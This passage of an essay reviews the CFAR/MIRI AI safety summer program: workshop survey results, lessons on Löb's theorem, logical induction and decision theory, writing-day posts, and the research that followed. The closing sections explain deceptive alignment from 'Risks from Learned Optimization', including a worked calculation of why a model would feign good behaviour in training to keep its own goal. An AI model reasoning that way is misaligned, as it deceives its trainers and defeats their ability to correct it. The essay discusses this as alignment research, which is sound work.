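Either of them would probably have struggled to measure this. A researcher who writes three papers one year and four the next has produced a third more, but may just have had easier problems. Variation of that size would hide a 10 percent gain. CFAR also chose its case studies from alumni who were doing work relevant to its mission, so anyone who learned the techniques and got nothing from them was unlikely to appear.

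Benson-Tilsen and Garrabrant gave no percentages, but they had attended the summer program itself. Benson-Tilsen said he had started reflecting on how he did research and looking for ways to improve, and that getting better at thinking about the big picture had been essential to his work on AI safety. Garrabrant also spent more time reflecting on how he worked, and he had formed long-term collaborations with people he would not otherwise have approached. The organizers hoped to teach these habits, though the collaborations might equally have come from spending three weeks living with other researchers.

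### The 2015 longitudinal study

CFAR had survey data on a much larger group, though from its mainline workshops. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by CFAR research associate Dan Keys, covered people who attended four-day workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. They completed one survey about a week before the workshop and another roughly a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 (69 percent) completed the second. Their average age was about 27. The study had no control group.

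He expressed each change as an effect size:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation before

An effect of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd. The main results were:

| Measure | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions helping more than hindering | 0.41 | yes |
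| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | yes |
| Rate of picking up useful techniques | 0.34 | yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Motivation while working | 0.24 | yes |
| Efficiency while working | 0.21 | no |
| Happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| Puzzle that requires considering two cases | 0.19 | no |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
| Useful conversations about biases and self-improvement | 0.02 | no |
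| Hours worked | −0.10 | no |

Participants said they found a new technique that worked for them every 59 days after the workshop, compared with every 98 days before it. They felt like doing the task at hand for 63 percent of their working time, up from 56 percent. They did not earn more or work longer hours.

The results on reasoning matter most for a program that trains researchers, but they were the least informative. Keys tested for poor calibration (being too sure or not sure enough), anchoring and framing effects, but the group showed no significant bias on any of them, so there was no improvement to detect. The remaining test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she is not, married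 Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell. Before the workshop 34 percent got it right, and afterwards 43 percent did. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.31), partly because Keys gave the puzzle to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half after it.

Self-reports without a control group can show that people describe themselves differently a year later, but not why. Participants might have improved anyway, signed up at a low point and recovered, or learned at the workshop which answers sound good. Keys examined these possibilities, and also whether the people who benefited least had failed to answer the second survey.

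Keys found little sign that the missing answers mattered much. If the 61 people who dropped out had not changed at all, the true effects would be 69 percent as large as the reported ones. He thought this assumption was too pessimistic. For the two most recent workshops, CFAR pressed people until 42 of 48 had replied, and the average effect in that group was the same as in the whole sample.

Steady growth from other causes also seems unlikely to explain the improvement. The time between the two surveys ranged from about 6 to 18 months, and people with a longer gap had not improved more. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at this age, compared with 0.24 in the study. But someone who signed up at a low point could have recovered completely within six months, so a longer gap would make no difference. Keys noted that many people signed up months ahead,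 which gave them time to recover before the first survey. He also asked CFAR's staff, without telling them why, whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. On average they said slightly high, but this was only their impression.

Learned answers are a more serious problem. Keys advised readers to give less weight to participants' answers about planning for obstacles and about their emotions being helpful, because the workshops taught people to value both. Planning for obstacles was one of the four questions behind the largest effect in the table, and the question about emotions produced the next largest. To get around this, CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant before and after the workshop.

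Keys had decided against a control group because it would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and making them wait a year. CFAR had run a small randomized trial in 2012, which found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve their problems, and the later study found both gains again. The summer program could have run a trial more easily, at least in 2018, because the organizers were turning away most applicants and could have chosen at random among those near the cutoff.

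Even if the workshops caused every change in the table, the summer program may have had different effects. It gave people more time to practice, which should have helped. But it also recruited mathematicians, who may have had less to learn about checking an argument than the general audience of a mainline workshop.

### Later doubts inside CFAR

Salamon has since acknowledged problems with the workshops that CFAR ran from 2012 to 2020. One that bears on the summer program is that CFAR does not know how the workshops produced their effects. She had seen people realize during a workshop that they could change parts of their lives they had taken for granted, but afterwards both they and the staff found it hard to describe what had happened. She was not sure that the rationality techniques were the main cause.

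She doubted that the workshops were just enjoyable parties, because alumni had often learned to look for other options when the obvious ones failed. Most people who want to mow the lawn, but find the mower broken and the shops closed, decide that it can't be done. CFAR's alumni would usually think of other options, such as calling gardeners and offering to rent a mower, even if they decided that these were not worth the cost. Such persistence would be useful in research. But if CFAR could not tell which part of a workshop produced it, it could hardly have known which parts to keep in a course for mathematicians.

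The other problem was that the techniques seemed to some of the staff to make it harder, or at least no easier, to learn unglamorous material from textbooks over a long time. They seemed to help with tasks that needed a quick insight or five minutes of hard thought. Salamon had heard a similar complaint secondhand from the head of a math program for young people. Either SPARC, a summer program for mathematically talented teenagers, or Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which many people in CFAR's circles had read, seemed to leave students keener on clever shortcuts than on gradually learning deep mathematics. She warned that she might have the details wrong.

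These are impressions, and nobody compared people who had learned the techniques with people who had not. If the impressions are right, this side effect was awkward for a program that served MIRI, because logical uncertainty and decision theory draw on mathematics that most people learn slowly and from books. It may have mattered less to participants who had already learned most of that mathematics. Garrabrant, for example, finished his doctorate within five months of returning home from the 2015 program.

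## The alignment course and the research days

In 2016 the program held a four-day CFAR retreat, then a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda, then three days of joint research. Anyone who arrived without the necessary mathematics had little time to learn it. This schedule comes from MIRI's recap of that summer, and neither organization published one as full for any other year.

### The 2016 schedule

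| Days | Activity |
|---|---|
| 4 | CFAR retreat |
| 1 | Rest |
| 2 | Course in MIRI's research agenda |
| 3 | Joint work on research topics |
| 1 | Day off |
| 3 | Forecasting practice, one-to-one talks with MIRI researchers, discussions of "security mindset", and planning of future research and collaborations |

These add up to 14 days, two fewer than the 16 MIRI reported. The other two were probably for arrival and departure, as they seem to have been in 2019. MIRI listed that year's program as running from 2 p.m. on 9 August to 11 a.m. on 24 August, which covers 16 dates but only 14 full days, and CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) calls it a "14-day program".

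The 2016 program had 12 working days, not counting two days off. The CFAR retreat, which was as long as a mainline workshop, took a third of them, the course a sixth, and joint research a quarter. Rationality training may have taken more than a third of the time, because the last three days included forecasting practice, which also trains judgment, but MIRI did not say how it divided those days.

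MIRI called the forecasting practice "Tetlock-style", after Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments. Forecasters give probabilities for events that will clearly either happen or not, and score themselves afterwards. A common score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. This is a good way to discover overconfidence. But most questions about advanced AI will have no answer for years, so participants would have had to practice on other subjects and hope that the habit carried over.

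Security mindset is a term from computer security for the habit of asking how an attacker could break a program, rather than only checking that it works on typical inputs. The idea applies to alignment because a capable AI that searches widely for ways to achieve a badly stated goal may find the cases its designers overlooked, even without intending harm.

The organizers did not publish the lessons from the 2018 crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory, but each subject has a standard problem that a small example can illustrate.

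### Reflection: trusting a successor

Suppose an AI, A, is about to build a successor, B, that will be better at mathematics. A takes an action only if it can prove, using a proof system T, that the action is safe. It plans to give B the same rule and proof system. B will find proofs that A could not, so A can't predict what B will do and has to approve B's way of deciding without knowing the decisions in advance. MIRI calls reasoning about a smarter successor "Vingean reflection", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

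A can easily prove that B will act only when T proves the action safe. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, it also needs to prove this for each action:

If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

That looks harmless, because A relies on T already. The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic. If □P stands for "T proves P", the theorem is:

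If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

Let P be "opening this valve is safe". If A could prove in T that a proof of P would guarantee P, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove P, whatever the valve does. The same holds for every other action, so an AI that could trust its own proof system in this general way could prove that every action was safe, and its safety rule would no longer rule anything out.

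The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, since checking a proof is a calculation. Together these give P, so T proves P. This argument can be written out in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". We assumed that T also proves "if T proves P, then P". T therefore proves "if T proves L, then P", which is L. Since T proves L, it also proves P by the argument above.

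A can still check any particular proof that B shows it, but it can't vouch in advance for all the proofs that B might find. A could give B a weaker proof system that T can prove reliable, but B would then have to give its own successor an even weaker one, and so on. MIRI called the search for a way around this the tiling problem, because the aim is an agent that can approve a successor like itself, which can approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor. The interns who attended the 2018 program concentrated on tiling agents that summer, and MIRI reported "substantial progress" on the problem.

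### Logical uncertainty: an unknown digit of π

Nobody has calculated the digit in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰ of π, so the natural probability to give to its being a 7 is 1/10. Ten cents would seem a fair price for a ticket that paid $1 if the digit was a 7.

But ordinary probability theory does not allow this answer. It has a rule that if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X, and it gives probability 1 to anything that logic guarantees. The digit follows from the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic. If it is in fact a 7, then

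P(the digit is 7) ≥ P(the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic) = 1

and each of the other nine digits has probability 0. Anyone who obeyed the theory perfectly would therefore already know the digit. The theory assumes that a reasoner has finished every calculation, which is the very thing that a computer with limited time can't do.

Some of the theory is still useful. If a mathematician proved that the digit was odd, we could raise the probability of a 7 from 1/10 to 0.1/0.5 = 1/5 in the usual way. But we still need a way to choose the initial 1/10. We can't just take it from the long-run frequency of 7s, because in 2018 nobody had proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π, and such a proof would be about the whole infinite sequence, not this digit.

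MIRI's answer changed while the program was running. MIRI reported that it had expected modest progress on this problem in 2015 and made "sizable progress" instead, though its two approaches still seemed incompatible. Later in 2016, after that summer's program, Garrabrant and his colleagues published a method called logical induction, which meets both requirements. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true. The prices must prevent any trader with a fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If no fast strategy can predict the digits of π better than chance, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near ten cents, because any other price would let some trader keep making money.

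The method is far too slow to use, and it guarantees good prices only in the long run, not for any particular digit. Still, participants in 2018 could study a worked-out theory of a problem that had still been open in 2015.

### Decision theory: playing against a copy

Two identical computer programs play a game once. They can't communicate, and each is designed to win as much money as possible for itself. Each has to cooperate or defect, and the table gives the first program's winnings.

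| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Program cooperates** | $2 | $0 |
| **Program defects** | $3 | $1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to causal decision theory, the program should consider only what its choice will cause, and its choice has no effect on the copy. If the copy cooperates with probability p, then

expected winnings from cooperating = 2p

expected winnings from defecting = 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

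Defecting is better by $1 whatever p is. But the copy does the same calculation, so both defect and get $1 each instead of the $2 each they would have received by cooperating.

The program could instead reason that it and the copy must make the same choice, because they are running the same code on the same information. They would then get $2 each if they cooperate and $1 each if they don't, so cooperating pays more. Many people find this convincing. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the program can no longer affect the copy's move, so cooperating gives up a dollar it could have had.

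MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, a guide for local groups studying the problems MIRI works on, opens by pointing out that dozens or hundreds of similar people will probably read the same page and reason in much the same way. It recommends that readers keep this in mind when they decide what to do next.

Even if we accept that the programs should cooperate, a technical problem remains. To compare its options, each program has to work out what would happen if it defected. But if its code makes it cooperate, "this program defects" is false in the same way as "2 + 2 = 5", and it is unclear what would follow from it. Researchers call such hypotheticals logical counterfactuals.

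Treating them carelessly can lead to absurd choices. Suppose a program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It first looks for a proof of the statement S: "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." It takes the $5 if it finds a proof within its time limit, and the $10 otherwise.

Given enough time, the program will prove S and take the $5, even though S looks false and the design seems safe. If the program found a proof of S, it would take the $5, so the first half of S would be true. The second half would also be true, because logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. A proof of S would therefore guarantee S, and the program's proof system can prove this from the program's code. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves S itself.

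### Embedded agency joins the three subjects

In all three topics, the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about. A newcomer could easily have missed this connection, since the topics come from logic, probability and game theory.

Standard theories of rational choice mostly treat an agent as if it were someone playing a video game. The player sits outside the game, affects it only through the controller, and can often learn all the rules. Nothing in the game can copy the player or alter the player's brain. A robot in a laboratory, however, is a small part of the world it has to understand, and the laboratory may also contain its source code, a copy of it, or the parts for its successor.

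Garrabrant and Demski published their account of embedded agency in the fall of 2018, a few months after that year's program, and divided it into four problems. The first is decision theory, where an agent has to treat its own choice as a fact about the world. The second is world-models. An agent is much smaller than its world and can't work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it needs something like logical uncertainty. The third is robust delegation, which includes building a successor the agent can trust. The fourth is subsystem alignment, where one part of an agent may end up pursuing a goal that conflicts with the goal of the whole. This problem had no crash course of its own in 2018.

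The 2019 participants were the first who could read this account before they came. It gave them a reason to study the three older subjects together, but it didn't show that solving these problems would make real AI systems safe. The program's teachers and visitors disagreed about how to make them safe.

### What happened on a research day

MIRI compared the three research days of 2016 to one of its research workshops. MIRI's *Research Workshops* describes a three-day workshop where most of the participants had been to earlier ones. They worked on various problems from agent foundations, including what happens when an agent that uses one decision theory can rewrite itself to use another. For example, a program that follows causal decision theory might expect someone to copy it tomorrow and make it play the game above against the copy. It can foresee that both will defect. If it rewrites itself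 today, the copy will inherit the change, so it has a good causal reason to become a program that cooperates with that copy.

The organizers did not publish a timetable for a research day, and there seems to be no hour-by-hour account by a participant. The closest account is Evan Hubinger's recollection in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* (2020). Hubinger attended in 2018 while he was a programming intern at MIRI. At the program he heard people talking about what they then called "optimization daemons", became interested, and joined some other participants in trying to "dig into this problem".

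The problem is a case of subsystem alignment. Hubinger explained it with a program that developers train to solve mazes. The program might learn rules about when to turn left or right, or it might learn to search through the possible paths and choose the best one, in which case it would have a goal of its own. The developers would know only that this goal led the program to the exit during training. If every training maze had a green door at the exit, the program might be looking for green doors, and nobody would find out until it was run in a maze where the green door was somewhere else.

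So at least one group formed through conversation about a question that interested its members, and Hubinger didn't mention anyone assigning them the question. This fits CFAR's description of 2019, when fellows practiced, for part of the time, choosing what to do based on their own interests, research tastes and confusions. Hubinger's group may not have been typical, though, because he was already working at MIRI that summer and the group went on to write a paper that was one of the interview's two main subjects.

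On research days, MIRI's staff seem to have acted more as collaborators than as lecturers. In 2019, MIRI promised applicants that participants and staff would spend "multiple days" trying to make progress on open questions together. The one-to-one talks of 2016 also let participants ask researchers about their own ideas and plans. Neither organization reported how many staff members took part or how they divided their time among the groups, so it is unclear how much help a typical participant got.

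There is also little information about what participants had produced by the end. MIRI wrote that the 2018 program finished with "a flurry of new analyses by participants". Many of these were probably blog posts, which everyone had a day to write that week. The titles collected in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* include logical uncertainty, decision theory and counterfactuals.

### How the later editions differed

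The 2018 program was the first event at CFAR's newly renovated venue in Bodega Bay, according to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2018), which describes the program as a chance for participants to build on each other's insights. Participants also heard about research outside MIRI from Daniel Filan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at UC Berkeley. In a short account published by CHAI (2018), Filan recalled discussing alignment problems with MIRI's researchers and with newcomers, and giving a brief overview of CHAI's work and his views on AI safety.

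MIRI (2018) compared the 2018 program favorably with earlier years in a post published on 30 September, eleven weeks after the program ended. MIRI thought the 2018 program, which was more mathematical, had been better at starting collaborations, both among participants and between participants and MIRI staff.

This was the organizer's own judgment, in a post mainly about its hiring and donations. MIRI hedged it with "seems" and did not say how many collaborations there were in any year. More collaborations would probably have formed in 2018 even with the same teaching. A group of 20, the number of places in 2017, contains 190 possible pairs, while a group of 30 contains 435. The six interns in the group also had many more chances than the others to work with MIRI's staff.

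The 2019 program had 31 participants, by CFAR's count, more than twice as many as in 2016. They practiced double crux and other techniques alongside their research. Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, and Paul Christiano of OpenAI visited and presented their research agendas.

Christiano's visit exposed participants to a disagreement about how to align AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger described Christiano's approach as "prosaic" alignment, which assumes that advanced AI will be a scaled-up version of current machine learning and looks for ways to align such systems. Hubinger said that many people at MIRI thought these systems were very unlikely to be aligned, so they were looking for a different way to understand or build AI. He thought the main crux was how hard it would be to make a trained system pursue the goal it was trained for, the problem his group had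 chosen in 2018. He was more optimistic about this than many of his colleagues at MIRI.

A participant who heard only MIRI's side might have concluded that logic and decision theory were the obvious place to start, but one who found Christiano more convincing had less reason to spend the research days on Löb's theorem.

### Whether three days were enough

MIRI's three-day workshop worked for people who mostly already knew the problems, and often each other. For researchers who had not worked much with MIRI, it held a separate workshop introducing the main research agendas in AI safety. In 2016 the fellows had a two-day introduction and then went straight on to a format that experienced researchers used.

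Other programs allowed more time for research. Teams at AI Safety Camp, which also brings together newcomers to AI safety, spend about a hundred hours on a project, according to *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. Three research days of eight to ten hours each would total 24 to 30 hours. MIRI's own interns had most of a ten-week summer for their research in 2018.

More experienced people didn't produce many finished results in a few days either. Just before the 2016 program, MIRI and FHI held a 22-day colloquium for AI researchers, which included four weekend workshops. It averaged 15 people a day, about the size of that year's fellows program. MIRI mostly reported discussion and early progress from the colloquium, along with some new formal approaches to logical counterfactuals, and several attendees helped develop test environments for AI safety. Attendees said the event would probably have benefited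 from more structure, which is a point in favor of giving newcomers a course first.

A few days can still be enough to find a good question, which is real progress in a field as unsettled as agent foundations. Garrabrant, for example, had proposed his conjecture about counterfactual reasoning at a workshop in 2015. In 2016 MIRI said the fellows program's primary focus was developing participants' problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions, together with a crash course on MIRI's current research, so producing results wasn't the program's main stated aim.

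For most newcomers, the three days were probably an introduction to research. They had time to choose a question, see their first ideas fail, and find out who they worked well with. Those who wanted an answer had to keep working after they went home, as Hubinger's group did.

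## The writing days and the research that came out of the program

Near the end of the 2018 and 2019 programs, attendees had a day to write up ideas they had been thinking about and publish them online. These posts are more direct evidence of what participants were working on than the organizers' descriptions.

The first writing day was 10 July 2018, the 14th day of the 18-day program. On the same day, the developers of LessWrong announced a trial version of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI alignment. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, and opened officially that October, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, the developers wrote that agent foundations was only one approach to alignment and that they wanted researchers with other approaches to join. Only invited members could post or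 comment on the new site, but every post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply.

*AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* lists 28 posts. A LessWrong reader asked why there were suddenly so many. The organizers had not expected that many either, since they had got "approximately two" the year before, which suggests that they had tried something similar in 2017.

The program held another writing day on 22 August 2019, two days before that year's program ended. Ben Pace, who announced the day on LessWrong, counted 34 posts in under 24 hours. The list he later compiled in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) has 33 entries, including his own announcement. It does not include John Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, which MIRI named as a highlight of the day and which may be one of the missing posts.

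### Why everyone published at once

In 2018 a visitor who had helped participants choose topics said the goal was for them to be able to "just sit down and turn an idea into a blogpost". Pace's *Announcement* of the 2019 day described it as practice in using a forum "as a research strategy". Alignment researchers did much of their arguing on these sites, so a newcomer who was afraid to post there would miss a lot of criticism. The exercise also suited Pace's views, since writing a blog post makes an idea explicit enough for strangers to check, and he was the reader who complained later that year that CFAR neglected explicit reasoning.

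Regular LessWrong readers, used to five or six posts a day, found it hard to keep up during the writing days. In 2019, one kept switching between posts, partly out of anxiety about welcoming newcomers well, and had to force themselves to comment. Another wanted someone to warn participants that a limited response might only mean there were too many posts, so that they would not be discouraged from writing more. A third proposed that each author toss a coin to decide whether to publish that day or the next.

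An organizer replied that most participants were not used to blogging and needed to practice the whole process, including publishing and getting feedback. The organizer compared holding a post back until after the program to waiting a week to send a worrying email. There was also too little time left for a second day of writing. Pace promised to repost the pieces a few at a time over the following weeks.

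Most posts got comments, though the worry about attention was reasonable. The median post from 2018 now has 5 comments, and the median post from 2019 has between 7 and 8. Two posts from each year have none. These totals include comments from later years, so the response on the day was smaller. In 2018 the organizers also hoped that participants would comment on each other's posts after finishing their own, but this happened less than they wanted.

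### Participants, staff and guests

People other than participants wrote some of the best-known posts. In 2018, Garrabrant and Demski of MIRI and Filan, who was visiting from CHAI, each wrote one. In 2019, Demski wrote one, Garrabrant wrote two, and Pace posted a question about why people vary so much in intelligence. Matthew Graves also wrote one, which MIRI listed under "staff and interns". MIRI listed Hubinger's 2019 post with the participants' work.

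A LessWrong post's score reflects readers' upvotes and downvotes. The scores below are from November 2025. A few people who wrote under pseudonyms may belong in the staff and guest rows.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts listed, without the announcement | 28 | 32 |
| Median score, all posts | 15.5 | 23 |
| Median score, known staff and guests | 58 (3 posts) | 65 (5 posts) |
| Median score, everyone else | 15 (25 posts) | 19 (27 posts) |
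| Highest score, known staff and guests | 87 | 86 |
| Highest score, everyone else | 55 | 165 |

The two highest-scoring posts from the 2018 program were by Garrabrant and Demski, not by participants, so they are a poor measure of the program. In 2019 a participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the two highest-scoring posts, *The Commitment Races problem* (165) and *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (122). But half of the participants' posts that year scored 19 or less.

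A score roughly measures how many readers came across a post and liked it, not whether its argument is correct. It also depends on who votes. The Alignment Forum counts its members' votes separately, and Pace's list on that site gives Wentworth's *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* 33 points, compared with 77 on LessWrong. A high score does not mean that people discussed the post. Wentworth's drew two comments, while a 2018 post by Joar Skalse with 11 points drew 11 comments. Votes also accumulate for years, so a post can gain from its author's later reputation. The small rise in participants' scores between 2018 and 2019 could easily come from changes in LessWrong's readership.

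MIRI's *August 2018 Newsletter* (2018) highlighted participants' posts that had scores of only 16 to 29 by 2025, although several others had reached 36 or more. In 2019, MIRI recommended five of the listed participants' posts. All five are now among the top eight by participants, but the recommendation may have contributed to their ranking.

### Two copies that want different things

Skalse's post was closer to the typical result of a writing day than Kokotajlo's. Skalse (2018) argued in *Two agents can have the same source code* that two agents running identical code can still optimize different utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and Skalse counted an agent as optimizing one if it pushes the world toward states with higher numbers.

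Imagine two copies of a program that tries to gain resources, and 10 units for them to compete over. If copy A ends up with a units and copy B with b, then their utility functions are

U_A(a, b) = a

U_B(a, b) = b

A pushes toward the state (10, 0) and B toward (0, 10), even though their code is the same.

Robert Miles, a reader, traced this to the word "I". The code amounts to "maximize the resources that I control", which does not define a utility function until we know which copy is running it. Graves agreed, and doubted that the argument went much further than such cases. Chris van Merwijk thought it did, because two identical worms in different places would want different things without having any concept of themselves.

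Another reader objected that very smart agents would avoid the conflict. Before learning which copy it was, each would rewrite itself to value both copies' resources:

U(a, b) = ½a + ½b

With this function, neither copy cares how they divide the 10 units, but both want to avoid a fight that would destroy some. Losing 2 units would lower the value for each from 5 to 4. Van Merwijk answered that an agent might not know it had copies, or might be unable to change its code before observing anything.

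Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, said he seemed to be missing some context from the program and asked why he should care about the result. Nobody answered him in the comments. One possible reason to care is that the result complicates the problem of trusting a successor. If an AI's goal refers to itself, even an exact copy that it builds will be a rival. Skalse's post, which takes about a minute to read, does not make this connection. The post shows that a writing day could get an idea tested by several capable people and still leave an outsider unsure what the idea was for.

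### Every logical inductor as a market

Wentworth's post was about logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices and requires that no fast trader can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. Garrabrant and his colleagues had produced such prices by simulating a market. But their requirement doesn't restrict how the prices are calculated, so a method unrelated to markets might also meet it.

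Wentworth set out to prove that this makes no difference. For any method that meets the requirement, some market of traders produces exactly the same prices.

A rough argument shows why this is plausible. If a qualifying method prices the claim "this digit of π is a 7" at ten cents, a rich trader can hold the market at that price by buying the claim whenever it costs less and selling it whenever it costs more. The trader can do the same for every other claim, as long as the money lasts. It would run out only if the other traders could make endless profits at the method's prices, and the requirement rules that out.

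The result means that researchers can think of any logical inductor as a crowd of traders. It may not explain much about how a particular inductor works, though, because in the rough argument one rich trader who already knows the right prices sets them almost alone.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* is about agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore who did what in the past. He called them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to any threat they believe.

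In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash. Agents in games like this therefore benefit from committing before the others do. An agent that works out what another commits to will adapt to it, whichever of them acts first, so each has a reason to commit before thinking much about the others.

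The danger is that both sides irreversibly commit to not backing down. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each resolve, before they meet, to punish anyone who bullies them, but have different ideas of a fair demand. He named two standard definitions of fairness from bargaining theory, and a small example shows how they can conflict.

Suppose two AIs could each get up to 10 units of value from a deal, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The second can have its full 10 as long as the first takes no more than 5. Beyond that, each extra unit for the first reduces the second's gain by 2 units. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives 5 to the first and 10 to the second (5 × 10 = 50). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have got, which is 6⅔ for both. If the first AI has committed to accept no less than 6⅔, and the second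 no less than 10, they can't make a deal. They end up at war because each also sees the other as the bully.

Kokotajlo answered several objections in the post. One was that such clever machines would never make such a stupid commitment. He replied that the race rewards committing early, when an AI might still know less than people do. He also argued that although threats and costly fights may be fairly rare among people, an AI could make a threat more credible by rewriting its own code. He was not certain that the problem was serious and called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", but a year later he added that he thought the problem was one of the most important things to think about.

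Yudkowsky later argued that only agents who behaved foolishly toward a committed opponent would get into these races. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. The other can agree with a probability p just under 5/6. The expected gain from the demand is then

6p < 6 × 5/6 = 5

so demanding $6 is worse than asking for $5, however early the person committed to it.

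Kokotajlo agreed that rational agents would probably handle the problem well. But the agents he was describing do not reason this way, and he was not confident that the AIs people build would reason so well. Another participant in the discussion had worked on the problem since 2009 with little progress, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general theory. The bargaining example shows part of the difficulty. If both AIs followed Yudkowsky's rule, each would consider the other's demand unfair and reject it some of the time. They would avoid a permanent war but still sometimes lose a deal that was good for both.

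The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, lists Kokotajlo's post on commitment races with its research and linked to it in an April 2026 research agenda. However, a LessWrong post from April 2025 calls commitment races a technical problem that superintelligence can easily solve.

The program's contribution is less clear. It probably helped Kokotajlo work out his argument, since he thanked Demski, Wentworth and Romeo Stevens for helpful conversations, and all three also posted on the writing day. But he noted that people had been thinking about the problem since 2009, and that Garrabrant and Demski had already described an important case of it. He added a general statement of the problem and gave it a memorable name.

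### Risks from Learned Optimization

The research most closely associated with the program is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a long paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Skalse and Garrabrant about what happens when machine learning produces something that is itself an optimizer. MIRI announced the paper on 7 June 2019 in *New paper* (2019).

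"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but the optimizer was the person who designed it, because the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

Machine learning can involve two optimizers. The first is the training process, or base optimizer, which adjusts a neural network until it scores well on the base objective that the programmers chose. If the resulting network also works by searching for good options, it is a mesa-optimizer, and what it searches for is its mesa-objective. Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces such a network. The prefix "mesa" comes from a Greek word and was chosen as the opposite of "meta". Evolution is a loose analogy. It selected people for passing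 on their genes, but people have goals of their own, and some choose not to have children.

The paper's main claim is that advanced machine learning may produce mesa-optimizers, and that their objectives may differ from the one the programmers trained them on, even when they do very well in training. In the paper's version of the maze example, every door in the training mazes is red. The programmers' objective is

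O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

but in these mazes it gives the same scores as

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

If a later maze has blue doors and some red objects, an agent with the second objective will skillfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a system pseudo-aligned, and uses "robustly aligned" for a system that still pursues the base objective in new surroundings.

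"Risks from Learned Optimization" splits alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Developers could avoid the inner problem if they could reliably prevent mesa-optimizers from appearing. Otherwise they would have to solve both.

The most worrying case in "Risks from Learned Optimization" was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect its own goal. Suppose a model's goal is to reach green arrows, but the programmers reward it for reaching the exit. If it goes to an arrow during training, it gets one arrow before training changes its goal. If it goes to the exit instead, it has, say, a 20 percent chance of keeping its goal until the programmers start using it, when it could reach 100 arrows. It can then expect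 0.2 × 100 = 20 arrows instead of 1. Such a model will behave better during training as its understanding of its situation improves.

In a 2021 interview with Hubinger on AXRP, Filan's podcast about alignment research, Filan objected that training rewards a model for what it does now, so it is hard to see why it would produce a model with goals about what happens after training. Hubinger replied that if a model has learned to look for red things and then learns that there will be more of them later, it will probably pursue those too, because training didn't teach it to distinguish later red things from current ones. He admitted that this was "very hand-wavy" and that the question was still wide open.

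The paper relies mostly on informal arguments. Hubinger told Filan that he was fairly confident that trained models would use search, but less sure that they would have a single coherent objective. He also said that nobody had an example of deceptive alignment. It might be hard to find an example in time, because a model that was good at deception would look safe until it was too late to correct it.

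### How far the paper began at the program

The clearest evidence is Hubinger's account, in the Future of Life Institute interview, of writing this paper with the others in his 2018 group. In another interview he named Mikulik as one of the people he worked with, and the interviewer remembered being at a conference with Mikulik in 2018, just after the program, when the group was writing the paper.

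The lists of posts partly support this. Hubinger, Skalse, Mikulik and Garrabrant all posted on the 2018 writing day. Van Merwijk commented on Skalse's post, but anyone on LessWrong could do that, so the comment does not show that he was there.

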